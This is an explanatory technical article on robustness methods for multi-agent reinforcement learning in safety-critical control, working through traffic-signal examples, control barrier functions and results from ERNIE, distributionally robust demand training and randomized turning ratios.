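# Robustness methods for multi-agent reinforcement learning in safety-critical control

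## What multi-agent policies are, and what can go wrong when they control equipment

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a process or a simulation of it responds, and the result receives a numerical score, called the reward. Over many repetitions, a training program adjusts the controller to increase the reward. This produces a policy, a learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains policies for several decision-makers, or agents, in a shared environment. Researchers have tried it on traffic signals, on the inverters that connect solar panels to a power grid, on groups of drones and on cars driving in a column.

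Errors in such systems can injure people or damage infrastructure. Yet the agents usually train in a simulator where, by default, sensors are accurate and no agent breaks down. Robustness methods change the training so that the team still works when a sensor is wrong, an agent fails or the surroundings differ from the simulator.

### Three traffic signals

For example, three traffic signals, A, B and C, might control neighbouring junctions on a main road. Every five seconds, each signal either keeps its current green or switches. Each has a detector that counts the cars waiting at its own junction, but receives no information from the other two signals. All three share one reward, which is the negative of the total number of cars waiting at the three junctions. If A releases a long line of cars just as B turns red, the queue at A shrinks and the queue at B grows by the same amount. Whether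 A made a good choice therefore depends on B, but A has no information about B.

The usual mathematical description of this situation is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by eight components:

$$(\mathcal{N}, \; \mathcal{S}, \; \mathcal{Z}, \; O, \; \mathcal{A}, \; P, \; R, \; \gamma).$$

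- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, here the three signals.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state $s$ is everything true of the road at one moment, including cars that no detector registers.
- $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ is the function that produces each agent's observation from the state.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ contains one action $a^i$ for each agent $i$.
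- $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action.
- $R$ is the shared reward, with value $r_t$ at step $t$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

Each agent has its own policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$, the probability of action $a^i$ given the history $\tau^i$ of that agent's observations and actions. The policy depends on the history because an agent that counts eight cars in a queue can't tell from that count alone whether the queue is growing or shrinking. Training searches for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

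An exact search for the best joint policy is infeasible for any problem of useful size. If each detector reports only "queue" or "no queue" and each signal acts just three times, there are 14 possible observation histories per signal, which gives $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ deterministic policies for one signal and about 4.4 trillion for the three together. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives the general result that the finite problem is NEXP-complete, which he describes as essentially doubly exponential. In practice, neural networks approximate a good joint policy, and nobody can tell by inspecting the resulting policy what it will do in a situation that training never produced.

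### Training together, acting alone

In a simulator, agents can use information that is not available on the street. In centralized training with decentralized execution, agents share information during training, but each acts on its own observations in use. Much of the sharing happens through a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward, or safety cost, an action will bring. A central critic for the three signals can take in all the queues and all three actions at once, and its estimates guide the updates of three separate policies. The critic is needed only for training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as removed or ignored at execution. A robustness method that changes only the critic therefore adds nothing to the roadside equipment.

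Value decomposition is another route. Let $Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected discounted reward to the team after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ at the joint history $\boldsymbol{\tau}$. Value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate it as a sum of individual terms:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(\tau^i, a^i).$$

Training uses the shared reward to correct the sum of the agents' $Q_i$ values, and afterwards each agent picks the action with its highest $Q_i$. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so raising any $Q_i$ never lowers $Q_{\text{tot}}$. In both designs, the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action under the learned team value, a property called individual-global-max.

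The approximation has a known weakness when signals must coordinate their choices. Suppose A and B stand so close together that the road between them jams unless both favour the main road or both favour the cross street. Matching choices are worth 10 to the team and mismatched ones 0. Adding a value for A's choice to a value for B's choice cannot reproduce all four team values. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the closest fit assigns 5 to each, which gives neither signal a basis for choosing. QMIX cannot represent this case either, because it requires A's better option to be at least as good as the other whatever B does. Amato says more generally that such factorizations should fail when the right action depends on what another agent does at the same time step. This condition is likely in tightly coupled equipment.

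Centrally trained methods also typically assume a fixed set of agents, and they often perform poorly when that set changes at deployment (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). For the three signals, this could happen if B were out of service for a week.

### Disturbances and worst cases

A disturbance is any departure from training conditions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a test suite with more than sixty tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment.

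An observation disturbance changes the information that reaches the policy, typically through sensor noise or time delays. For example, a detector at B might report three cars when twelve are waiting. Faults in messages between agents also count, because a received message is part of what an agent observes. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which messages arrive late, corrupted or not at all, and gives the example of autonomous vehicles that collide after misjudging one another's positions.

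An action disturbance changes a command after the policy issues it and before it takes effect. For example, the policy at B selects green for the main road, but a faulty relay keeps the light red. An environment disturbance changes how the world responds, while readings and commands stay intact. There may be more traffic than in the simulator, drivers may brake later, or a lane may be closed.

Any of these disturbances may be random or adversarial. In the adversarial case, a second program searches for the most harmful disturbance. This program can simulate a real attacker, but engineers also use it to find harmful disturbances that could occur by chance but that random sampling would take very long to produce.

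Every robustness method has to fix which disturbances it is meant to withstand, and that range is the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$. In their simulated power network Li and colleagues, for instance, let electricity demand vary between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal value. Minimax training then looks for the policy that does best against the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi, u),$$

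where $J(\pi, u)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under disturbance $u$. The single-agent form of the idea goes back to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recounts.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows by counterexample that a team can go wrong if each agent guards against its own worst case. For example, the worst day for signal A might be a surge from the north, and for signal C a surge from the south. Each then prepares for a different day, and their combined plan may not be the best response to either. The paper's method instead computes one worst case for the whole team and derives every agent's values from it. The paper applies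 this method to VDN, QMIX and a related method, and reports better results than the non-robust versions in simulated building ventilation and a StarCraft game when conditions differ from training.

The same work shows a drawback of caution. One of its uncertainty sets lets an adversary choose the next situation with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If the worst possible situation is worth zero, guarding against this adversary is equivalent to multiplying the discount factor by $1 - \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 32% of its value instead of 90%. The policy becomes short-sighted, which is wasteful unless the future really is that unreliable.

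Qu and colleagues also prove that if the real environment lies inside the uncertainty set, the robust value is a lower bound on the value the team would obtain there. The theorem does not cover environments outside the set. For the three signals, a set that spans 70% to 130% of normal traffic gives no bound for the evening of a football final, when traffic is heavier than that, and widening the set to cover that evening may lengthen queues on every other evening. Someone has to choose the set, using engineering judgement, before the theorem can be applied.

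### Robustness, resilience and safety constraints

In everyday speech a robust system is one that survives trouble. Engineers need a finer division. Robustness is how well performance holds while a disturbance lasts, and resilience is how well performance recovers after the disturbance has ended. Li and colleagues, who needed to measure the two separately for a study of 82,620 experiments, define robustness as the average of $J(\pi, u)$ over the disturbances in the uncertainty set:

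$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\, J(\pi, u) \,\big].$$

The episode begins in an ordinary starting state, and the disturbance $u$ acts throughout. For resilience, the episode begins in a state $s_u$ that the disturbance $u$ has already brought about, and runs on without further trouble. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted reward when policy $\pi$ starts in state $s$ and nothing disturbs it. Resilience is the average of this value over disturbances and over the states they leave behind:

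$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\big[\, V^{\pi}(s_u) \,\big].$$

Both formulas average over disturbances, whereas the minimax objective uses the worst one. This difference matters for safety because a policy that scores 100 under nine disturbances and 0 under a tenth has an average of 90 but a worst case of 0.

In two simulated cases from the same work, each with a pair of quadrotors (small four-rotor drones), the policy had one property but lacked the other. In the first case, the drones had to hold separate target positions. The policy was resilient, because the drones flew back to their targets without difficulty once an attack on their observations had ended. It was not robust, because while small adversarial errors continued, they reached roughly the right area but drifted off the exact points. The policy in the second case was robust enough that the drones still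 reached their shared goal when the simulator added more and larger obstacles. But it was not resilient. When the drones started from a disturbed state close to the goal, with no further disturbance, they accelerated too hard, overshot and failed to settle.

The second pair also had minor collisions on the way to the goal, but still counted as somewhat robust because robustness is measured by reward. A safety constraint, by contrast, is a limit the system must respect whatever the reward, such as a minimum distance, a voltage band or, for traffic signals, the rule that crossing streams never have green at the same time. Suppose the reward penalizes each pair of conflicting greens as much as 1,000 waiting cars, and the fault occurs once in 100,000 decisions. The average penalty is then equivalent to 0.01 waiting cars per decision, which is negligible next to a queue of twenty. Conversely,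 three signals that always show red in every direction satisfy the constraint but let no traffic through.

### Safety filters

Training on reward does not guarantee that a policy will meet safety constraints, so engineers often add a separate safety filter that checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break a constraint. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) place this filter between the decision-making algorithm and the physical system, and want it to intervene only when necessary.

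Many filters rest on a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h(x)$ that measures the safety margin in state $x$. The state is safe as long as $h(x) \ge 0$. A condition known since Nagumo's work in the 1940s requires that $h$ must not be falling when it reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern version, which also applies at every point inside the safe region. In its simplest form it reads

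$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of the margin, $u$ is now the control input, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink no faster than $\alpha$ times its present size.

Let $h$ be the gap between two cars beyond the minimum distance they must keep. The condition limits their closing speed to $\alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the limit is 5 m/s at a gap of 10 m and 2 m/s at 4 m. A car that starts at 10 m and follows the limit exactly has 3.7 m left after two seconds and 1.4 m after four, and never uses up the gap. If the policy proposes closing at 3 m/s when the gap is 10 m, the filter lets the action through. If it proposes 8 m/s, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the nearest permitted action, which is 5 m/s. If the cars are already 2 m too close ($h = -2$ m), the condition requires the gap to widen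 by at least 1 m/s.

All this assumes that $h$ is measured correctly and that some action can satisfy the condition. If the sensor reads 10 m when the true gap is 6 m, the filter permits 5 m/s when the true limit is 3 m/s. Real cars also need time to brake, so the condition may have no solution. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, 2026) attributes this failure partly to overestimated braking and conflicting constraints.

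Another type of filter uses a simpler, trusted backup controller that takes over when the learned policy cannot be relied on. In one variant, model predictive shielding, the filter predicts what would happen if the learned policy ran for one more short interval and the backup controller then took over, for instance to brake to a standstill. If the predicted path stays safe and ends in a state that the backup can hold, the filter allows the learned action. Otherwise the backup takes control at once. Kim and colleagues point out that this filter can interrupt a learned policy that would have stayed safe on its own, because it tests whether a rescue by the backup would succeed.

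### What a method has to fit

Adding robustness to the training code is comparatively easy. Li and colleagues insert disturbances where the agents and the simulator exchange data, so the existing agent and environment programs can stay unchanged. They alter the observations the agents receive, the actions the agents send, and the simulator's parameters to represent changes in the environment. The method by Qu and colleagues also builds on existing code but replaces the training target.

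A policy's success with the training code gives little information about whether it will work with the control equipment. A signal controller enforces minimum green times, a grid has protection devices that disconnect a faulty line, and operators can intervene in both. If the policy at B signals a switch before the minimum green time has passed, the controller blocks it. This is an action disturbance for the policy, even though every component has worked as designed. A policy trained without such blocked actions may respond badly to them.

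Four questions follow for any application. Did the developers change the training, the critic, the filter or the hardware? What did the change have to fit? What did they test, and did they test it only in simulation, on the real system, or in a hardware-in-the-loop test, where real control equipment is connected to a simulated process? What did they leave untested? For example, successful simulator trials with noisy detectors do not show how a signal policy will handle a stuck relay or an operator who switches one junction to manual.

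## Traffic signals in simulation: adding a robustness term to the training loss

Suppose the detector at signal B reports nine waiting cars when there are eight. A sensible policy should do much the same thing either way, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this. In the simulator the count is always right, so two policies that earn the same reward there can react very differently to a miscount. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training loss that penalizes this sensitivity. They tested their method, ERNIE, mainly on simulated traffic signals.

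### The penalty

A training program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy networks to lower a number, the loss. One algorithm that Bukharin and colleagues started from is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which has a central critic. Its policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i A^i \log \pi^i_\theta(a^i \mid o^i)\Big], \qquad A^i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi^i_\theta(b \mid o^i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i}, b)\big).$$

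Here $o^i$ is agent $i$'s observation, $Q$ is the critic's estimate, and $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ is the other agents' actions. For signal B, $A^i$ is the critic's estimate for the action B took minus the average estimate over B's options, with the actions of A and C held fixed. If the estimate is −20 for B's action and −24 on average, $A^i$ is 4, and lowering the loss makes that action more likely.

ERNIE keeps this loss and adds a second term:

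$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[R(o^i;\theta)\big], \qquad R(o^i;\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi^i_\theta(\cdot \mid o^i + \delta),\; \pi^i_\theta(\cdot \mid o^i)\big).$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is an error in the reading, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error considered, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. $D$ measures how far apart two outputs of the policy are. For policies that output probabilities, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For Q-learning, where the network outputs a value for each action, $D$ is an ordinary distance between the two lists of values. The penalty is a regularizer, a term that steers training towards one kind of solution. The technique is called adversarial regularization because the penalty includes a search for the worst perturbation.

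Two policies for B might both switch with probability 50% at eight cars but differ at nine, where the first switches with probability 95% and the second with 55%. When $\varepsilon$ is one car, the penalty is about 0.495 for the first policy and 0.005 for the second. If the two earn similar rewards, training now favors the second.

The inner search targets the reading that changes the policy's output most, even if another reading would do more harm. The loss therefore penalizes a flip between two equally good phases as much as a flip from a good phase to a terrible one. ERNIE differs here from minimax training, where the adversary is optimized to lower the reward.

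### Searching for the worst reading

An exact maximum over $\delta$ is out of reach for a neural network, so the program approximates it with a few steps of gradient ascent:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \eta\, \nabla_\delta D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o + \delta_k),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big).$$

The search must start from a small nonzero error $\delta$, because the divergence is at its minimum at $\delta = 0$ and has no slope there. Each step, of size $\eta$, moves the reading in the direction that changes the output fastest. If $\delta$ grows beyond $\varepsilon$, the program cuts it back. After $K$ steps, the program holds $\delta$ fixed and makes one ordinary update of $\theta$.

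Bukharin and colleagues found this version useful but unstable. Several agents learning at once already make training unstable, and the moving target of the inner search seems to make it worse. Their remedy comes from the Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the perturbation the follower. Since the $K$ steps are just a computation that depends on $\theta$, the final perturbation is a function $\delta_K(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives a gradient with two parts:

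$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta_K}\,\frac{\partial \delta_K}{\partial \theta}.$$

The plain version uses only the first part. The second part accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the policy, so that an update does not just move the sensitivity elsewhere. It involves second derivatives, but a finite-difference approximation needs only two backward passes.

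### Wrong actions and very large teams

A second penalty concerns team members that act wrongly. It applies to the central value estimate, with parameters $\omega$:

$$R^A(s,\mathbf{a};\omega) = \max_{\mathbf{a}'} \big(Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega) - Q(s,\mathbf{a}';\omega)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ may differ from $\mathbf{a}$ in the actions of at most $m$ agents. The program looks for the worst change greedily, one agent at a time, which takes about $|\mathcal{A}| \times N \times m$ evaluations for $N$ agents with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each. For four signals with two options and $m = 1$ that is eight evaluations. In the experiments $m = 1$ was enough. When the test program adversarially changed a random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time, the penalized version kept a higher reward than the two baselines.

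The penalty can also favor an inaccurate critic over an accurate one. In the earlier example of two signals whose choices are worth 10 if they match and 0 otherwise, the correct $Q$ incurs a penalty of 100, while a $Q$ of 5 everywhere incurs none. The regularizer suits teams in which no single member should matter much, which is often not the case for tightly coupled equipment.

For large populations, Bukharin and colleagues extend ERNIE to mean-field methods, which replace the other agents with a distribution of their states, $d_s$, and an average action. The adversary shifts $d_s$ within a limited Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the share of the population moved times how far it moves. For traffic signals, the adversary might move 5% of the junctions from short queues to long ones. The program implements the limit as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the distance from the adversary's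 objective. In a game where agents spread out over landmarks, the mean-field version scored higher than the baseline, and its score fell more slowly as noise grew.

### What the theorem guarantees

A policy is Lipschitz smooth with constant $L$ if its action probabilities change, in total, by at most $L$ times the change in the observation. At $L = 1$, a reading that is off by 0.01 shifts at most half a percentage point of probability from one action to another. ERNIE's main robustness theorem says that if no reading is ever off by more than $\varepsilon$, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then the value $V^{\tilde\pi}$ of the policy with wrong readings satisfies

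$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof tracks the effect of the disturbance over time. At each step, the wrong reading changes the action probabilities by at most $L\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps, the probabilities of the traffic states may have drifted by up to $tL\varepsilon$, and the discounted sum of this drift gives the bound.

The values of any two policies differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, the gap between receiving a reward of 1 at every step and receiving −1 at every step.

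| $\gamma$ | $L\varepsilon$ | Bound on lost value | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 20 |

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's bound is 200, which is already the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when $L\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1 - \gamma$, and useful when it is much smaller. An exact sum of the proof's two parts gives half the published bound, but 100 is still too loose to provide much of a safety margin.

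Suppose the detector input runs from 0 for an empty approach to 1 for forty cars, so that a miscount of one car changes it by 0.025. For a useful guarantee that keeps the published bound at a tenth of the largest gap with $\gamma = 0.99$, $L$ can be at most 0.04. The signal's probability of switching then differs by no more than two percentage points between an empty road and a full one, so the signal nearly ignores the detector. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is twenty points, which is more reasonable, but a reward twenty steps away then counts for only 12% of its value.

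The bound is so loose because it covers the case where every small deviation does lasting damage, whereas real queues often clear after a poor choice. A policy can therefore be far more robust than the theorem guarantees, but showing this requires tests.

Another theorem in the same work guarantees that a smooth, nearly optimal policy exists whenever the environment is smooth, meaning that small changes in the state cause small changes in rewards and transitions. The smoothness it guarantees is modest. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and environment constants of 1, a policy within 1 point of the optimum may need an $L$ of up to 277. At that value, the robustness bound is informative only if readings are accurate to within 0.00036. The policy in the proof also chooses joint actions from the full state, which separate signals with their own detectors cannot do. Neither theorem covers faster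 cars or changed traffic flows, although the experiments do.

### When the right action must change abruptly

Some control tasks have thresholds. For example, a car 60 m from the stop line may be able to brake for a yellow light when a car at 50 m can't. Suppose the policy's distance input is scaled from 0 to 1 over 100 m. A two-option policy with $L = 10$ then needs 18 m to go from a 5% to a 95% probability of switching. In the middle of that stretch, it chooses more or less at random.

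Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out that a single Lipschitz constant for all situations can rule out the optimal policy. A local constant, which may differ between regions of observations, is less restrictive. ERNIE's penalty is local because it covers only points within $\varepsilon$ of observations that occur in training. If a railway crossing sends the signal a 0 or a 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, no permitted perturbation turns one into the other, so the policy can still react sharply to a train. But if the policy needs to change sharply at a threshold in a continuous reading, the penalty discourages the change that the reward encourages, and the balance depends on $\lambda$, which is the same everywhere. Bukharin and colleagues suggest letting $\lambda$ depend on the state as future work.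 They also argue that a policy with sharp jumps is usually fragile, so a smoother one may do better when readings are wrong.

Work on single robots supports both sides of this. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that stronger smoothing reduced performance on a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for speed. They then gave a real four-legged robot sudden sideways commands at double the usual speed, without pauses. The robot fell over with the unsmoothed policy and kept walking with the smoothed one. This last result is a video demonstration with no count of trials, but it shows that a smooth policy can cope with an abrupt change in its commands, which is different from having to make an abrupt choice itself.

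Q-learning controllers have a further problem because they pick the action with the highest value. When two values are nearly equal, a tiny error can flip the choice, however smooth the values are. The robustness theorem does not apply to such a policy. The flip does little harm if the two values are accurate, but may do a lot if they aren't.

### The results on the simulated grid

Bukharin and colleagues trained four signals on a two-by-two grid with 400 m roads and 700 cars an hour in each entry lane. The signals chose an action every second. The reward combined queues, waiting, delay, phase changes, cars served and emergency stops. Emergency stops had a weight of 0.25, half that of queue length, so these scores measure traffic flow and provide little information about collisions.

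The COMA results are averages over five runs, and scores closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Training conditions | Observation noise 0.1 | Observation noise 1.0 | Car speed 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA alone | −93.97 | −108.05 | −113.24 | −108.45 |
| ERNIE | −78.39 | −86.37 | −102.45 | −91.73 |
| ERNIE without the Stackelberg part | −83.07 | −84.66 | −101.37 | −91.69 |

ERNIE scores higher than COMA in every column. Under the larger noise, its lead is 10.8 points, about 3.6 times the standard error implied by the reported spread. This comparison matters most to an operator choosing a controller for those conditions, and it is the one that matches Li and colleagues' definition of robustness.

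The results differ when each policy is compared with its own training score, which measures the sensitivity that the penalty is supposed to reduce. Under the larger noise, ERNIE's score falls by 24.1 points and COMA's by 19.3, so the penalty did not reduce sensitivity on this test. The difference between the two drops is only about one standard error, too small to show that ERNIE made the policy more sensitive. ERNIE's score falls less than COMA's under the smaller noise (8.0 points against 14.1) and with faster cars (13.3 against 14.5). A small drop does not by itself make a policy good, because a signal that ignored its detectors would lose nothing to detector noise and could still be useless.

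Much of ERNIE's advantage is therefore already present in the training conditions, where it leads by 15.6 points. One possible reason is that training was short, at five episodes of 3,000 seconds, or about four simulated hours. A regularizer that stabilizes learning can help a lot early in training. This explanation fits the results of a separate test with ten random starts, in which the best runs of all the methods were equally good and ERNIE mainly improved the bad ones. It is unclear whether the lead would persist with longer training.

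The Stackelberg part did not help under disturbance here. The plain version averaged slightly better in all three disturbance columns, although the differences are well within the spread between runs.

ERNIE's lead over COMA also disappeared on larger networks. Bukharin and colleagues copied the four trained signals to fill a four-by-four grid, where COMA scored −384.17 and ERNIE −394.14, and a six-by-six grid, where COMA scored −330.55 and ERNIE −337.25. However, the benefit depends heavily on the underlying algorithm. In the same test with QCOMBO, a Q-learning method, ERNIE improved the four-by-four score from −401.64 to −217.21.

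In another comparison, QCOMBO policies trained with random Gaussian perturbations instead of the inner search held up well against Gaussian noise in the test but did poorly when car speeds changed. Later work has tested ERNIE against disturbances it was not designed for. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran ERNIE's official code on top of VDN in a StarCraft combat game, using Wolfpack, an attack that targets one agent after another. ERNIE's average win rate was 97.5% without an attack and 43.2% under Wolfpack. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar pattern in other methods, which often did well against the attack they had trained on and much worse against a new one. Both papers were promoting their own defences, and a combat game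 is very different from road traffic, but a penalty on small reading errors offers no obvious protection against a teammate doing the wrong thing.

### Training on the worst traffic

Unlike a miscounted queue, an unusual rush hour can make a policy fail even when every reading is correct, because the policy was not trained on such traffic. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) change the training traffic rather than the loss. Distributionally robust training prepares a policy for the worst member of a set of probability distributions, here distributions of where cars enter and leave the network.

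The network is a three-by-three grid with distances taken from central Athens. All nine signals share one policy, which is trained in three stages with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

1. The baseline policy learns on one evenly spread pattern of 4,800 cars an hour.
2. A second network, the worst-case estimator, learns to make trouble for this policy, whose parameters stay fixed. There are eight demand patterns, one from drone recordings of Athens and seven synthetic. Every 600 seconds the estimator receives the average speed and density at each junction and outputs eight weights $w_k$ that sum to 1. The next ten minutes of traffic follow the mixture $\sum_k w_k \lambda^{(k)}$, where $\lambda^{(k)}$ is the inflow of pattern $k$. The estimator's reward is the total time that cars then spend waiting.
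3. The estimator's parameters stay fixed while the signal policy trains further on the traffic it selects.

Adding the robustness term cut the average queue in the worst pattern by 51.2%, from 105.2 cars to 51.3. The lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 m/s. On a pattern from a model of Sioux Falls, which neither policy was trained on, the queue fell from 65.7 to 38.4 cars. The baseline's worst pattern was the one from the Athens recordings, which suggests that policies trained on tidy synthetic demand may do poorly on real traffic.

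These gains have at least three possible causes: the focus on the worst case, the greater variety of traffic, and the additional training. The study did not include a policy trained further on an equal mix of the eight patterns, which would have helped to separate them. Greater variety alone can help, since in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a model trained on several demand patterns held up better on unseen patterns than one trained on a single pattern.

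*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, partly answers this question. Its baseline policies cycle through all eleven of its demand groups, so variety no longer explains the difference. The estimator also keeps learning alongside the signals. In the earlier version, it reflected only the old policy's weaknesses, and the worst pattern changed after retraining. The follow-up tested four algorithms on a five-by-five grid and a model of Monaco. For PPO in Monaco, retraining cut the worst-case queue by 74.39% and the average queue by 75.45%. Percentages this large need some care, because a baseline whose queues grow without limit looks worse the longer the simulation runs.

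Each of the eight demand patterns in the Athens work carries 5,000 cars an hour, so every mixture of them does too. The estimator can therefore redistribute traffic but cannot add any, and the uncertainty set leaves out surges like the one on the evening of a football final. Robustness to the worst demand pattern also does not guarantee that every driver is treated well. The model trained on several patterns may still give little priority to movements with few cars, because its reward is total delay.

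### Randomizing the turns

Randomization of the simulator needs no adversary at all. The program varies some property of the simulation at random and relies on the policy to learn a response that works throughout the range. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, do this for turning ratios, the shares of cars that go left, straight or right. At the start of each episode, the program multiplies each ratio $r_m$ by a random factor and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

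$$r'_m = \frac{r_m(1+\xi_m)}{\sum_k r_k(1+\xi_k)}, \qquad \xi_m \sim U(-\delta_{\max}, \delta_{\max}).$$

If 60% of cars go straight, 30% turn left and 10% turn right, and the draws are −0.4, 0.4 and 0, the new shares are about 41%, 48% and 11%. Huang and colleagues argue that with fixed ratios, a policy can memorize a timetable that suits the usual build-up of cars and stop responding to the detectors. They did not randomize traffic volume, because waiting times rise with volume whatever the policy does, and training could reward a policy for a quiet episode rather than a good decision.

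The test road is a calibrated model of five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in the commercial simulator Vissim. The policies were trained on peak traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour, then tested at that volume and at an off-peak 1,800. Each signal observed its own junction and the neighbouring ones.

| Controller | Peak travel time (s) | Peak waiting time (s) | Off-peak travel time (s) | Off-peak waiting time (s) |
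|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 383.92 | 352.87 | 129.20 | 50.74 |
| MaxPressure | 265.79 | 285.93 | 126.57 | 45.96 |
| Learned, fixed ratios | 249.54 | 215.47 | 130.27 | 50.02 |
| Learned, randomized ratios | 230.58 | 231.01 | 124.37 | 44.09 |

MaxPressure is a simple rule that favours the movement with the greatest difference between the queues before and after the junction. Off-peak, the policy trained without randomization had longer travel times than MaxPressure and even the fixed timetable. With randomization, its travel times were shorter than both, though only slightly shorter than MaxPressure's. At peak, travel time fell by 7.6% but waiting time rose by 7.2%. Average waiting time exceeds average travel time in two of the peak rows, so the two measures presumably count different vehicles or periods, and it is hard to say which one a driver would notice.

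The off-peak test mainly changes traffic volume, which training never varied. That makes the improvement more impressive as a case of transfer, but it does not show how well the policy handles unusual turning shares. Extreme shares also lie outside the training range. Because training varies the turning ratios by multiplying them, a ratio of zero stays zero, and the policy never trains on a detour that opens a new turning movement.

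Evidence from other road networks suggests caution about using randomization as a general remedy. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods for handling differences between simulator and street, using a second simulated environment in place of the street. Except in tests where signal changes were delayed or forbidden, a method that helped on one network could fail on another, and in some cases every method did worse than no remedy. The most effective methods generally estimated the quantity that had changed, such as the true number of cars behind a noisy count. Randomization, which tries to make the policy less sensitive to the change, tended to recover less of the lost performance.

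### What each method requires

| | ERNIE | Worst-case demand | Randomized turning ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the training code | New term in the policy or Q-value loss, with a gradient search over observations | Second learning program that sets the traffic; policy network and reward stay the same | A few lines that redraw the ratios before each episode |
| Extra computation | 62% more time in a three-agent test | 3,200 simulated hours on top of 7,500 | Almost none per episode |
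| Tuning | $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$, number and size of search steps | Demand patterns, length of each window, the estimator's own training settings | Width of the random range |
| Simulator access | None beyond ordinary training | Control of inflows during an episode | Control of turning ratios between episodes |

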